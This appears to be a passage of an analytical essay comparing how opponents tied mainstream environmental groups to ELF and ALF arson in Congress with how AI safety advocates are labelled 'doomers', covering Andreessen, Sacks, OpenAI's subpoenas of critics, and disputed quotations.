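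The billboard had a negative radical flank effect on the counter-movement, though sociologists usually look for such effects among protesters. Donna Laframboise, a critic of the UN's climate panel and the other speaker to withdraw, had no part in the billboard but said it had harmed her reputation. "Suddenly, we were all publicly linked," she wrote, to an organisation that thought it acceptable to equate people worried about the climate with psychopaths.

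## Congress asks mainstream environmental groups to answer for arson, 1998–2006

Between 1998 and 2006, members of Congress linked environmental groups to violence. They had more power than Heartland, a private think tank, because they could subpoena witnesses, write new crimes into law and press for reviews of a charity's tax exemption. They also had less to lose than Heartland, whose donors could punish it within weeks for an offensive advertisement. And they could point to people who were burning down buildings in the name of the environment, which made for a stronger attack than a photograph of Kaczynski.

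In June 1998 a House subcommittee on crime held a hearing on "ecoterrorism" that focused on radical groups. One of the witnesses was Ron Arnold, who had done much to popularise the term. Over the next seven years, Republican committee chairmen turned to organisations that lobbied and filed lawsuits, and asked them to answer for crimes that strangers had committed.

### Arson without an organisation

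The arsonists used two names, the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF). The ALF began in Britain in the mid-1970s and spread to the United States by the end of the decade. Members of Earth First! founded the ELF in Brighton, England, in 1992, when others in the group wanted to give up crime. Neither front had dues or a membership list. Jarboe, the head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, testified in *The Threat of Eco-Terrorism* (2002) that people joined the ALF by taking "direct action" against a company or person that used animals. They then took credit for the crime in the front's name, through a spokesman who claimed not to know them and relayed their message to reporters.

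In October 1998 the ELF claimed responsibility for the fires that destroyed a restaurant and four ski lifts at the Vail resort in Colorado, causing $12 million in damage. The resort was expanding into the habitat of the endangered lynx. In August 2003 a fire claimed on an ELF banner destroyed an unfinished apartment building in San Diego. The builder put its losses at about $22 million, and more than 400 people had to leave their homes.

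Jarboe estimated that the two fronts had committed more than 600 criminal acts since 1996 and done over $43 million of damage. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Eco-terrorism Specifically Examining the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front* (2007), the official record of a May 2005 hearing, contains higher totals. The committee's chairman, James Inhofe of Oklahoma, spoke of 1,100 "acts of terrorism" and $110 million in a decade. John Lewis of the FBI counted more than 1,200 incidents since 1990, a figure he said included crimes that activists had merely claimed on their websites. Arson fell in a category that made up only about a tenth of the incidents.

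Inhofe acknowledged that neither front had killed anyone. "Plainly, I think they are lucky," Lewis told him, and there had been very close calls. At a timber company's office in Monmouth, Oregon, a fire chief pulled back his volunteers just before the roof fell in. In Sandy, Utah, a firebomb failed to go off after an ALF member planted it without knowing that a caretaker was asleep in the next room.

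David Martosko, research director of the Center for Consumer Freedom, a group partly funded by restaurant and food companies, gave the committee another reason to distrust the clean record, which was that activists could choose what name to claim an attack under after seeing its result. When booby-trapped envelopes cut people in Canada, a previously unknown group called the Justice Department claimed them, so the ALF could still call itself nonviolent. This is a good reason to ignore the ALF's description of itself, but it matters less to the movements' overall record, because the count Fleming cites, four fatal attacks in nearly four decades, covers attackers under any name.

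### The McInnis letter

The pressure on lawful groups began before the attacks of September 11, 2001. That July, LA Indymedia's *Loggers Try to Demonize Environmental Groups as 'Terrorists'* (2001), a repost of a newspaper article, described an effort to associate such groups with sabotage and have the government remove their tax-exempt status. The timber company Boise Cascade, whose Oregon office had burned, was then lobbying to open more national forest to commercial use, so it had more than one reason to dislike environmentalists.

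Scott McInnis, a Colorado Republican whose district included Vail, chaired the House subcommittee on forests. On October 3, 2001, as colleagues denounced the hijackers on the House floor, McInnis complained that "some people have turned a blind eye" to eco-terrorism. According to Salon's *Terrorizing the environmental movement* (2001), he did not say who, but immediately afterwards he named the Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters and said that such organisations should step forward and condemn eco-terrorism.

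On October 30 McInnis and six other House Republicans wrote to those two groups and to Greenpeace, Earthjustice, the World Wildlife Fund, the National Wildlife Federation and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They asked each group to "publicly disavow" eco-terrorism by December 1. They wrote that sabotage had not reached the scale of the World Trade Center attack but was "no less deplorable", and that Americans could not tolerate political violence "either overtly or through silence".

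The seven congressmen had set a deadline and said in advance that silence was a form of tolerance, so a group's failure to answer could be used against it. Arnold had made the same request of the Sierra Club in 1980, as a private citizen, and had used its refusal as evidence. Joshua Penry, the subcommittee's staff director, told Salon that nobody meant to connect the groups with terrorists and that they could decline to answer if they condemned the saboteurs elsewhere. He was vaguer about a group that said nothing at all, saying, "We'll let the public decide."

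The groups disagreed about how to respond. Carl Pope, the Sierra Club's executive director, said, "We have been denouncing eco-terrorism since before Scott McInnis knew it even existed," and pointed out that the club had offered rewards for the capture of saboteurs. The Sierra Club and Greenpeace sent curt replies to that effect. Buck Parker of Earthjustice refused to dignify the letter with an answer and asked whether McInnis would also write to anti-abortion groups about the murders of doctors. The National Wildlife Federation complied, condemning property destruction in letters to the congressmen and The New York Times. Its spokesman, Phil Kavits, said saboteurs threatened the whole environmental movement.

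Kavits had a point, and so did McInnis when he wrote that public condemnation would send the arsonists a message. People who burn buildings for a cause may care what others in the cause think of them. But the Sierra Club had already condemned the arson publicly and put up money to back its position. John Passacantando, who headed Greenpeace USA, thought the letter was really meant for the public, since reporters were calling Greenpeace about it before it arrived. He believed the congressmen wanted to weaken opponents of oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. The calls are decent evidence that someone wanted publicity, but they don't show that this was the motive.

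McInnis sometimes drew the distinction between lawbreakers and legitimate environmentalists that the letter had blurred. At a 2002 conference attended by industry executives, he said that legitimate environmentalists had "sometimes very sound messages", according to an article that GMWatch reposted. The organisers had refused to admit environmentalists to the conference.

### The hearing of February 2002

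McInnis's subcommittee held a hearing on February 12, 2002, about what McInnis (2002) called "eco-terrorism and lawlessness on our National Forests" in *Opening Statement for the Honorable Scott McInnis*. The case for holding the hearing was reasonable. In *Testimony of Congressman George R. Nethercutt, Jr*, Nethercutt (2002), a Washington congressman who had signed the October letter, argued that arson and intimidation in rural areas got little press coverage. Twenty-six FBI field offices were working on ALF and ELF cases, and Jarboe admitted that the bureau had made no arrests for several recent attacks on federal land agencies.

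Jarboe did not accuse any large environmental group of supporting the arsonists. He came closest when he remarked that disaffected members of Greenpeace had in 1977 founded the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which cut fishing boats' drift nets. This counts slightly in Greenpeace's favour, since the founders had left Greenpeace to do it.

Some critics thought the subcommittee had focused on the wrong danger. Pendleton (2002), a witness whose grandfather's logging business had gone bankrupt after vandals attacked its equipment, told members that their concern with eco-terrorism was "incomplete" rather than wrong. PEER, an organisation of environmental employees in government, was harsher, saying that eco-terrorism "would not even make the chart" if Forest Service workers ranked their daily problems, and that McInnis's aim was to equate environmentalists with terrorists. It also warned that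 the hearing would give extremists a platform, and Craig Rosebraugh, a former ELF spokesman whom McInnis had subpoenaed, used it as one. His *Written Testimony* (Rosebraugh, 2002) began with the Declaration of Independence on the duty to throw off a despotic government. The Washington Times (2002) reported his complaint that Congress was harassing him "for simply voicing my ideological support".

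### Inhofe looks for the money

At the Senate hearing three years later, Inhofe directly accused "mainstream activists" of supporting the ELF and ALF. He said the two groups needed "money, membership and the media" and had received help from these activists with each. He promised to question the "essential support" that the groups got from mainstream organisations.

Martosko's evidence mostly concerned People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a large animal rights charity. Some of the payments were real, including $1,500 to the "North American Earth Liberation Front" that PETA recorded on its tax return. During the 1990s PETA also gave or lent $70,990 in connection with the defence of Rodney Coronado, whom a court later sentenced to 57 months in prison for an arson at Michigan State University. According to Martosko, PETA gave $5,000 to Joshua Harper, who was awaiting trial over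 a campaign against an animal-testing company, and $2,000 to a man who had been an ALF spokesman.

PETA's lawyer, Jeffrey Kerr, replied in writing that the $1,500 had helped Rosebraugh pay legal fees after a grand jury subpoenaed him. He said the Coronado money had paid for lawyers and a bond, and that the loan had since been repaid. The tax authorities had reviewed these grants in a 20-month audit and left PETA's exemption in place. Martosko said PETA's spokespeople had given several contradictory explanations of the $1,500.

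Paying a defendant's legal fees is not the same as funding the crime, and unpopular defendants need lawyers too. But a donor who had read that tax return could reasonably ask PETA why it had chosen these defendants. Statements by PETA's own people were stronger evidence against it. In 2001 Bruce Friedrich, a PETA campaign director, told an animal rights convention that blowing things up and smashing windows was "a great way to bring about animal liberation". That is hard to reconcile with Kerr's assurance that PETA did not condone violence.

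Martosko made a much graver charge, that PETA's president, Ingrid Newkirk, had known about the Michigan arson beforehand. He cited a prosecutor's sentencing memorandum, which stated that days before the fire Newkirk had arranged for Coronado to send her material from the laboratory. Martosko called this a "finding of fact", although a sentencing memorandum is one side's argument to a judge. Nobody prosecuted Newkirk. Barack Obama, then a senator on the committee, asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which had investigated the fire, whether the charge was true. The bureau answered that it had found no evidence of it. Its answer appeared in the printed record long after the public hearing where Martosko made the charge.

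The charitable payments that Inhofe and Martosko documented all came from animal rights and animal welfare groups, not environmental organisations. Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out at the hearing that the Animal Liberation Front and Earth Liberation Front had received money from mainstream activists but not from mainstream environmental groups. Inhofe replied, "There is a dollar relationship between them."

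David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, then told Lautenberg that nobody else had mentioned the Sierra Club. That was true at the time, but about half an hour later Inhofe asked for other mainstream organisations with ties to criminal activism. Martosko answered that "it depends on how loosely you want to define those ties" and named the Sierra Club. One of its board members, Paul Watson, had told a convention, "There is nothing wrong with being a terrorist, as long as you win." Watson was also a founder of Sea Shepherd and, according to Martosko, had trained Coronado. Watson's board seat was a real connection, and Sierra Club members had good reason to object to his remark, but neither showed that the club had paid or helped an arsonist.

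Lewis of the FBI told Vitter that burning down a housing development took only a container of petrol and something to light it with, which undermined the premise that the fronts depended on outside money. The committee did make modest gains by investigating the fronts' own accounts. Before the hearing, Amazon stopped paying the ELF commissions on book sales through its website, and the fronts stopped receiving online donations.

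### What the Democrats objected to

Lautenberg, Obama and James Jeffords, a Vermont independent who sided with the Democrats, condemned the arsonists but objected to Inhofe linking mainstream environmental groups to them. Jeffords said that no evidence connected any mainstream group with the ELF's crimes, and compared the charge to blaming the National Rifle Association for the Oklahoma City bombing because the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, had been a member. Lautenberg warned the committee "not to proclaim guilt by association". Obama worried that Americans would equate mainstream groups with violent ones, and that legitimate groups would find it harder to raise money.

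The FBI's ranking of the fronts as the leading domestic terrorist threat was also debatable. Lewis based it on the amount of crime and damage and how widespread the incidents were. By that measure, many burnt vehicles and wrecked laboratories outranked the anti-abortion movement's killings, which by Lautenberg's count included at least five fatal attacks on doctors since 1993. Obama noted that the FBI had recorded about 60 incidents by the fronts in 2004, compared with more than 7,400 hate crimes in 2003.

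Inhofe's definition of terrorism helped make the total so large. He opened by saying that the Patriot Act, the security law of 2001, defined terrorism to include force against "people or property". But the Act's definition of domestic terrorism requires "acts dangerous to human life". A night-time arson would usually meet that test, but the graffiti and glued locks that the fronts also claimed would not. Jeffords had added to the record a report that gave the correct wording, written by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee. Thompson argued that the government was neglecting right-wing terrorists and had asked to testify, but Inhofe's committee refused (EHS Today, *Senate Committee Refuses Thompson's Request to Speak about Domestic Terrorism*, 2005).

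The day before the hearing, nine large groups, including the Sierra Club, Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote to the committee, this time without waiting for a demand. They condemned all acts of violence, "including those committed in the name of environmental causes", and warned that some earlier bills could have covered nonviolent protest. Jeffords put the letter in the record. Although it contained the disavowal that McInnis had wanted, Inhofe still told Lautenberg that the connection existed.

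### New laws and longer sentences

The American Legislative Exchange Council, in which state legislators and companies write model laws together, drafted an Animal and Ecological Terrorism Act for states to adopt. It targeted people who raised money for such crimes as well as those who committed them, and it proposed a public registry of offenders. A financial link like the one Inhofe alleged would have had legal consequences under such a law.

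Congress took the narrower step of amending the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992. Lewis had asked for changes to the law because it did not cover many of the tactics in use. The main example was Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign to ruin the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. Attackers had badly beaten Huntingdon's British managing director outside his home in 2001, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups. Inhofe devoted a second hearing to SHAC in October 2005 (*Opening Statement by Chairman Inhofe*, 2005).

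Inhofe sponsored the Senate bill that became the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in November 2006. The Act punishes people who intentionally destroy property, or put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, in order to damage or interfere with a business that uses animals. It also protects firms and people connected with the target, such as suppliers and relatives. The maximum sentence rises with the harm, from a year for minor damage to life imprisonment if someone dies. The Act exempts peaceful protest protected by the First Amendment and does not count losses from a lawful boycott as damage. *The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act*, a chapter in a book critical of the law, emphasizes the change from "protection" to "terrorism" in the law's title. The new title applied the word "terrorism" even to minor offences with a maximum sentence of one year.

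The Act did not cover ski resorts, forests or apartment buildings, so it would not have applied to the fires at Vail or San Diego. Prosecutors also did not need it to punish SHAC, since a jury had convicted six of the campaign's activists under the old law that March.

The arsonists themselves received long sentences. In 2000 Jeff Luers set fire to vehicles at a car dealership in Eugene, Oregon. A state court gave him nearly 23 years under ordinary arson law, a sentence that was later reduced. In 2007 federal judge Ann Aiken sentenced ten members of the network behind the Vail arson and many other fires. For several of them she applied a "terrorism enhancement", a sentencing rule from the mid-1990s that sharply raises the recommended term when a crime was meant to coerce or punish the government. The longest of the ten sentences was 13 years. Environmentalists could object to the terrorism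 label, but the people sentenced had admitted to serious crimes.

### The FBI's files on lawful groups

The suspicion affected lawful groups more directly when the FBI investigated them. In September 2010 the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reported on FBI investigations of Greenpeace, PETA and several peace activists between 2001 and 2006. The FBI had investigated PETA to learn whether its leaders were funding or directing the ALF, as Inhofe had also asked. The Inspector General accepted that the FBI had properly opened most of these cases, but found that the facts in one did not justify any investigation and that the FBI had unreasonably kept another open for six years.

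The Greenpeace findings were also mixed. Agents had good grounds to investigate a protest in Alaska that might have damaged an energy facility. In Texas, agents spent three years investigating plans to protest against Exxon and Kimberly-Clark, and used physical surveillance, but gave little or no reason to suspect a federal crime. The FBI also filed some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience under "Acts of Terrorism", which put the people involved on a watchlist.

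Readers drew opposite conclusions from the Inspector General's report. Lawfare's *FBI Did Not Target Domestic Groups Based on 1st Amendment Activities* described it as exonerating the FBI, since it found that no group had been targeted for its speech. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010) led with the improper investigations and the "factually weak" evidence behind them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Version of "Domestic Terrorism" vs. the First Amendment* (2026) stresses that the FBI made false statements to Congress and the public, although in the Inspector General's summary those statements concern peace protests, not environmental ones. According to Deutsche Welle's *Secret surveillance*, the FBI maintained that nobody had told it to reform its procedures, although the report made six recommendations, including clearer guidance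 for agents on when to classify a protest case as terrorism.

These findings show that officials could treat lawful activists as terrorism suspects on thin evidence, but not that McInnis or Inhofe caused this. The FBI had its own reasons to broaden its investigations after September 11, and the Inspector General found similar faults in how it handled pacifists, who were not the subject of either man's hearings.

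### What the mainstream groups lost

"We want to destroy environmentalists by taking away their money and their members," Arnold told The New York Times in 1991, as quoted by GMWatch (2002). Membership and income, along with polls, would therefore be a fair test of the letter's effect. But comparing the figures before and after the letter cannot isolate that effect, because it came seven weeks after September 11, when the groups had already gone quiet on their own. Mittelstaedt (2001), in *Environmental Groups Drop Campaign Criticizing Bush*, reported that the Sierra Club had dropped all its work against the administration's policies within days of the attacks, and a Greenpeace spokesman said that staff had "lost the stomach" for some of their fights. Donations could have fallen that winter because of the attacks, the groups' silence, the recession or McInnis's campaign, while donors' dislike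 of President Bush could have raised them enough to hide a loss among people who believed the accusation.

The Southern Poverty Law Center, which had studied the ELF and had no wish to flatter it, wrote in 2002 that American environmentalists still had a "largely positive image" and that most people associated them with the Sierra Club's peaceful lobbying. This was an observer's impression rather than a poll finding.

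In Congress, the groups kept the Arctic refuge closed to drilling throughout these years, so if Passacantando was right about the letter's purpose, the letter failed. But they lost on logging. McInnis sponsored the Healthy Forests Restoration Act, which made it easier to thin and log federal forests, and it became law in December 2003 over the objections of the Sierra Club and others. Wildfires in southern California had killed more than 20 people weeks earlier, and the fires probably moved more votes than anything McInnis had said about the ELF.

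## The label "doomer", 2023 to summer 2026

Opponents of AI safety advocates could use an existing word, "doomer", whereas Ron Arnold had to popularize a new one before anyone could use it against the Sierra Club. "Doomer" was already internet slang for a person resigned to disaster, and some people who feared AI applied it to themselves. In August 2023 Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, wrote "I'm a doomer" in a post that Dazed reproduces. He added that he sided with the accelerationists on almost everything, with the one exception of the effort to create AI with general human-level ability.

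People on LessWrong had a related, half-joking shorthand, "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The term apparently goes back to a 2009 comment by a programmer, Tim Tyler, and it became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A person at 5% and a person at 90% can see how far apart they are, but "doomer" gives no number. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the confusion this causes. Its writer had taken the word to mean someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and found that they understood it differently. The writer also thought that outsiders used the word more than the people it described, and that it turned an opinion, which evidence might change, into an identity.

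### Andreessen and the accelerationists

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates effective accelerationism to May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it. Its followers called their opponents doomers or "decels", short for decelerationists. By July 2024, "decel" was common enough for Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) to define it, neutrally, as someone who thinks AI and other technologies are developing dangerously fast and should be deliberately slowed down. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the word to the accelerationists' own candidate.

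Marc Andreessen wrote the accelerationists' best-known texts. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

Andreessen did also argue against the risk itself. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it has no drives left over from evolution, it will no more come alive and decide to kill us than a toaster will. This doesn't address the usual worry that a very capable system could do terrible harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, whether or not it is alive. But he also asked what observation would prove those who warn of extinction wrong, and they should answer that question.

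Andreessen then questioned their motives, which he said he would not normally do. He borrowed the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers", in which sincere reformers campaign to ban alcohol and smugglers profit from the ban. He wrote that AI safety experts and ethicists "are paid to be doomers", and that anyone paid a salary or grant to spread alarm is probably a bootlegger. By the same reasoning, readers should also discount Andreessen's own claims, because his firm invests in AI companies.

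Andreessen made a different charge against sincere advocates, that "AI risk" had become a cult. He named the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family as examples of what California produces, and said that cults have trouble staying clear of the line that leads to "violence and death". He cited calls for airstrikes on data centres, but no one in the movement who had hurt anybody. His suggestion that the movement could lead to violence came well before there was an attack to cite.

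In the same essay, Andreessen used "doomer" for people who expect extinction, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect AI to destroy jobs. He did not apply the word to himself, though he agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do bad things.

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" that he said had lasted six decades. He added that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with an accusation of murder. His argument also omits the lives that a delay would save if it prevented a disaster. The two camps disagree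 about whether a delay would save more lives than it lost.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within hours, AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis posted, "This is the doomer terrorist opening salvo," according to The Independent. Other accelerationists declared that the doomers had won. The board had the authority to remove its chief executive, and had said he was not consistently candid with it. It briefly gave the job to Shear, the self-described doomer, but Altman was back in charge within days.

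### From California to the White House

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over grave harms. TechCrunch reported that some venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send startup founders to jail. The Brookings Institution called this one of many misrepresentations of the bill. Anyone could check the rumour against the bill's text, whereas a charge of cultism can't be checked that way. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, so the veto is poor evidence that name-calling works.

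Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that required more transparency from the leading developers and protected whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in September. By then the accelerationists had allies in the federal government. Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive, was the White House's AI czar. Around the middle of the year, Sacks wrote of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", which he blamed for warnings about lost jobs. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks was arguing in August that humans were still in control of AI.

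In October Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written to suit itself, often because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Sriram Krishnan added that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

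Suspicion of a company that asks for regulation is healthy, and Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53. But the law put its burden on the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, which makes it an odd way to hurt startups. If the big companies had expected an easy advantage from it, more of them would probably have supported it. Dario Amodei replied that critics were making inaccurate claims about Anthropic's positions, and said he agreed with Vance about maximising helpful uses of AI and minimising harmful ones. Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use.

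Albergotti (2025), who had spent years weighing corporate claims, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one editor's judgement, though it fits what Amodei was saying long before there was a bill he could exploit. It also exposes a tension in the accusations, since a person who truly expects disaster is not running a fear campaign for profit. Andreessen's "Baptists and bootleggers" theory is hard to refute because it covers both sincere believers and profiteers. He wrote that even reformers who are right end up as cover for somebody's scheme.

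### The billion dollars

Sacks posted his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, claiming that money from effective altruists had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of the field is the best evidence for the claim. Roytburg says the map shows hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and traces much of their funding to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud at his exchange, FTX. Weiss-Blatt puts their combined giving at more than $1 billion and calls the result "top down" rather than grassroots.

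Some organisations do pay for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. Without the payment, most of those viewers would probably never have seen ControlAI's message.

Sacks cited a survey as evidence that such spending had changed American opinion. In it, 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so we cannot infer the donors' effect from the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks the billionaires talk about. If the donors were trying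 to spread fear of extinction, they do not seem to have made it most people's main worry about AI. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on the map, said that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also wanted AI's benefits to be realised.

At Davos in January 2026, Sacks used the same survey differently. According to Bove (2026), *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, he observed that optimism about AI was lower in Western countries and warned that a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the race with China. Pessimism across the West needs a broader explanation than a few donors. His examples of the danger were a possible 1,200 state AI laws and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had also asked for limits on data centres, and neither politician's proposal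 depended on a forecast of extinction.

### What four "doomers" want

By now the word covered people who wanted very different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods, so he asks governments to stop anyone from doing so. Amodei thinks the danger is serious but still builds AI systems. He wants "responsible and thoughtful regulation", tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and no federal ban on state AI laws. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, wants to examine powerful ones before their release. Checking whether a model can break into a bank's computers doesn't require a view on extinction. Wiener wants the largest developers to disclose more about safety and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

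These four people's demands differ in kind, not just in degree. Yudkowsky's demand would shut down Anthropic, Amodei's company. In a debate that Albergotti quotes, Liron Shapira, a commentator who shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, called Anthropic "arguably the biggest offenders" because its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

When an opponent calls all AI safety advocates doomers, a rebuttal of one can pass for a rebuttal of the rest. If Andreessen's toaster argument were sound, Yudkowsky would be wrong, but a model could still help a hacker, and an engineer who reported a safety failure could still need protection. Andreessen also asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. Testing models and publishing the results is the obvious way to find out, and sceptics who dismiss the testers as doomers are rejecting evidence that might prove their own view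 right.

There is still a decent case for the word, because people need a short name for those who think AI may bring catastrophe, and "AI safety advocate" rather implies that they are right. Many of them share funders, former colleagues and forecasts, so it is reasonable to call them a network. Journalists also use the word without malice. Bove defines the doomer mindset as the view that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity and might even cause society to collapse.

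But Bove's definition is far looser than one based on an 80% chance of extinction. If only 39% of Americans think AI does more good than harm, the definition could include a large part of the country. "AI pessimist", which the forum post suggests, would work as well for a journalist and does not also mean a member of an apocalyptic cult. People in a network who share donors can still disagree about what a legislature should do, so "doomer" is least useful in debates over bills, where opponents most like to use it.

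### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI tied some of its critics to a business rival, not to extremists. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin. Encode had worked on SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill, then accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. He said Musk had never funded or even spoken to Encode.

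Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded publicly. He wrote that Encode had got involved in a lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that a safety group siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions". He said that subpoenas were routine and that deputies often delivered them as part-time work. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had commented on how to harmonise it with other rules, and that the company had left its staff free to support SB 1047.

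Kwon had a point about the brief, since a company in court may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying a supposedly independent ally. Asking for documents is also better than asserting the link on social media. He also published the nine requests, which the newsletter thezvi reprints with hostile commentary in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk, but one asked for all of Encode's funding sources, and another for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they involved Musk. Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, which lawyers then negotiate down. That may be true, but a group of three people has to hire a lawyer to do that.

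The case of Tyler Johnston, who later studied the backlash against AI safety, is harder to explain. Johnston and his watchdog group, the Midas Project, said they had no part in the lawsuit, yet they received similar demands for their communications about the restructuring. Johnston said that in practice this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to. If OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded the group, he said, the answer would have been "man I wish". Kwon's reason was that the Midas Project had campaigned on Musk's side of the question, but agreeing with Musk isn't evidence that he paid them.

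The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* records dissent from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote "this doesn't seem great". He thought writing this might put his career at risk, though he also believed that Musk was "certainly out to get us". OpenAI was still worried about Musk in April 2026, when it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for anti-competitive behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The worry may have been sincere, but when Kwon defended the subpoenas he offered no evidence that Musk had paid either group.

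### After Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 companies early access to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, and officials began discussing a formal government review of new models before release. President Trump had revoked a similar Biden policy on the first day of his second term.

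Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the administration's reversal with some relish. Casey Newton, who wrote it, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the reversal is clear enough from the events. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in June 2025 and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

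The change was only partial. Officials had been pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop state bills on AI safety and transparency. The administration was also defending in court its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Meanwhile, other officials were working to get Mythos into more government agencies. Sacks had left his post as czar for a seat on the president's council of science advisers. The government was alarmed by hacking, which Andreessen had accepted as a danger in 2023, so officials could adopt the testers' policy without conceding anything to Yudkowsky. They also kept using the word "doomer". That April, after the attack on Altman's home, Krishnan was still addressing "the doomers".

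## Extreme statements and how they are quoted: airstrikes and burning laboratories

A quotation seems safer to trust than a label such as "doomer", because the words are the person's own rather than the accuser's. Two quotations have been especially useful to opponents of AI safety advocates. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes airstrikes on data centres. In the other, John Sherman, briefly the spokesperson of a respected safety nonprofit, talks about people burning down AI laboratories. Tan uses both in his essay on the attack on Altman's home. The alarming words are real, but most critics who repeat them have left something out.

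### Three questions about a quotation

A reader can test a damaging quotation by asking whether it is accurate, whether its context changes the meaning, and whether the speaker represents the people being blamed.

A misquotation, or an accurate quotation without its context, gives the audience a straw man, a position the opponent does not hold. Quoting an unrepresentative speaker misleads in a different way, which the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin called the "weak man" in 2006. The accuser correctly reports a real but weak position, refutes it, and then acts as if this had refuted the whole opposition. Everything the accuser says may be true, but the audience still gets a false idea of how strong the other side's case is. It is fair to refute a weak argument, since somebody may believe it, but misleading to present it as the best available.

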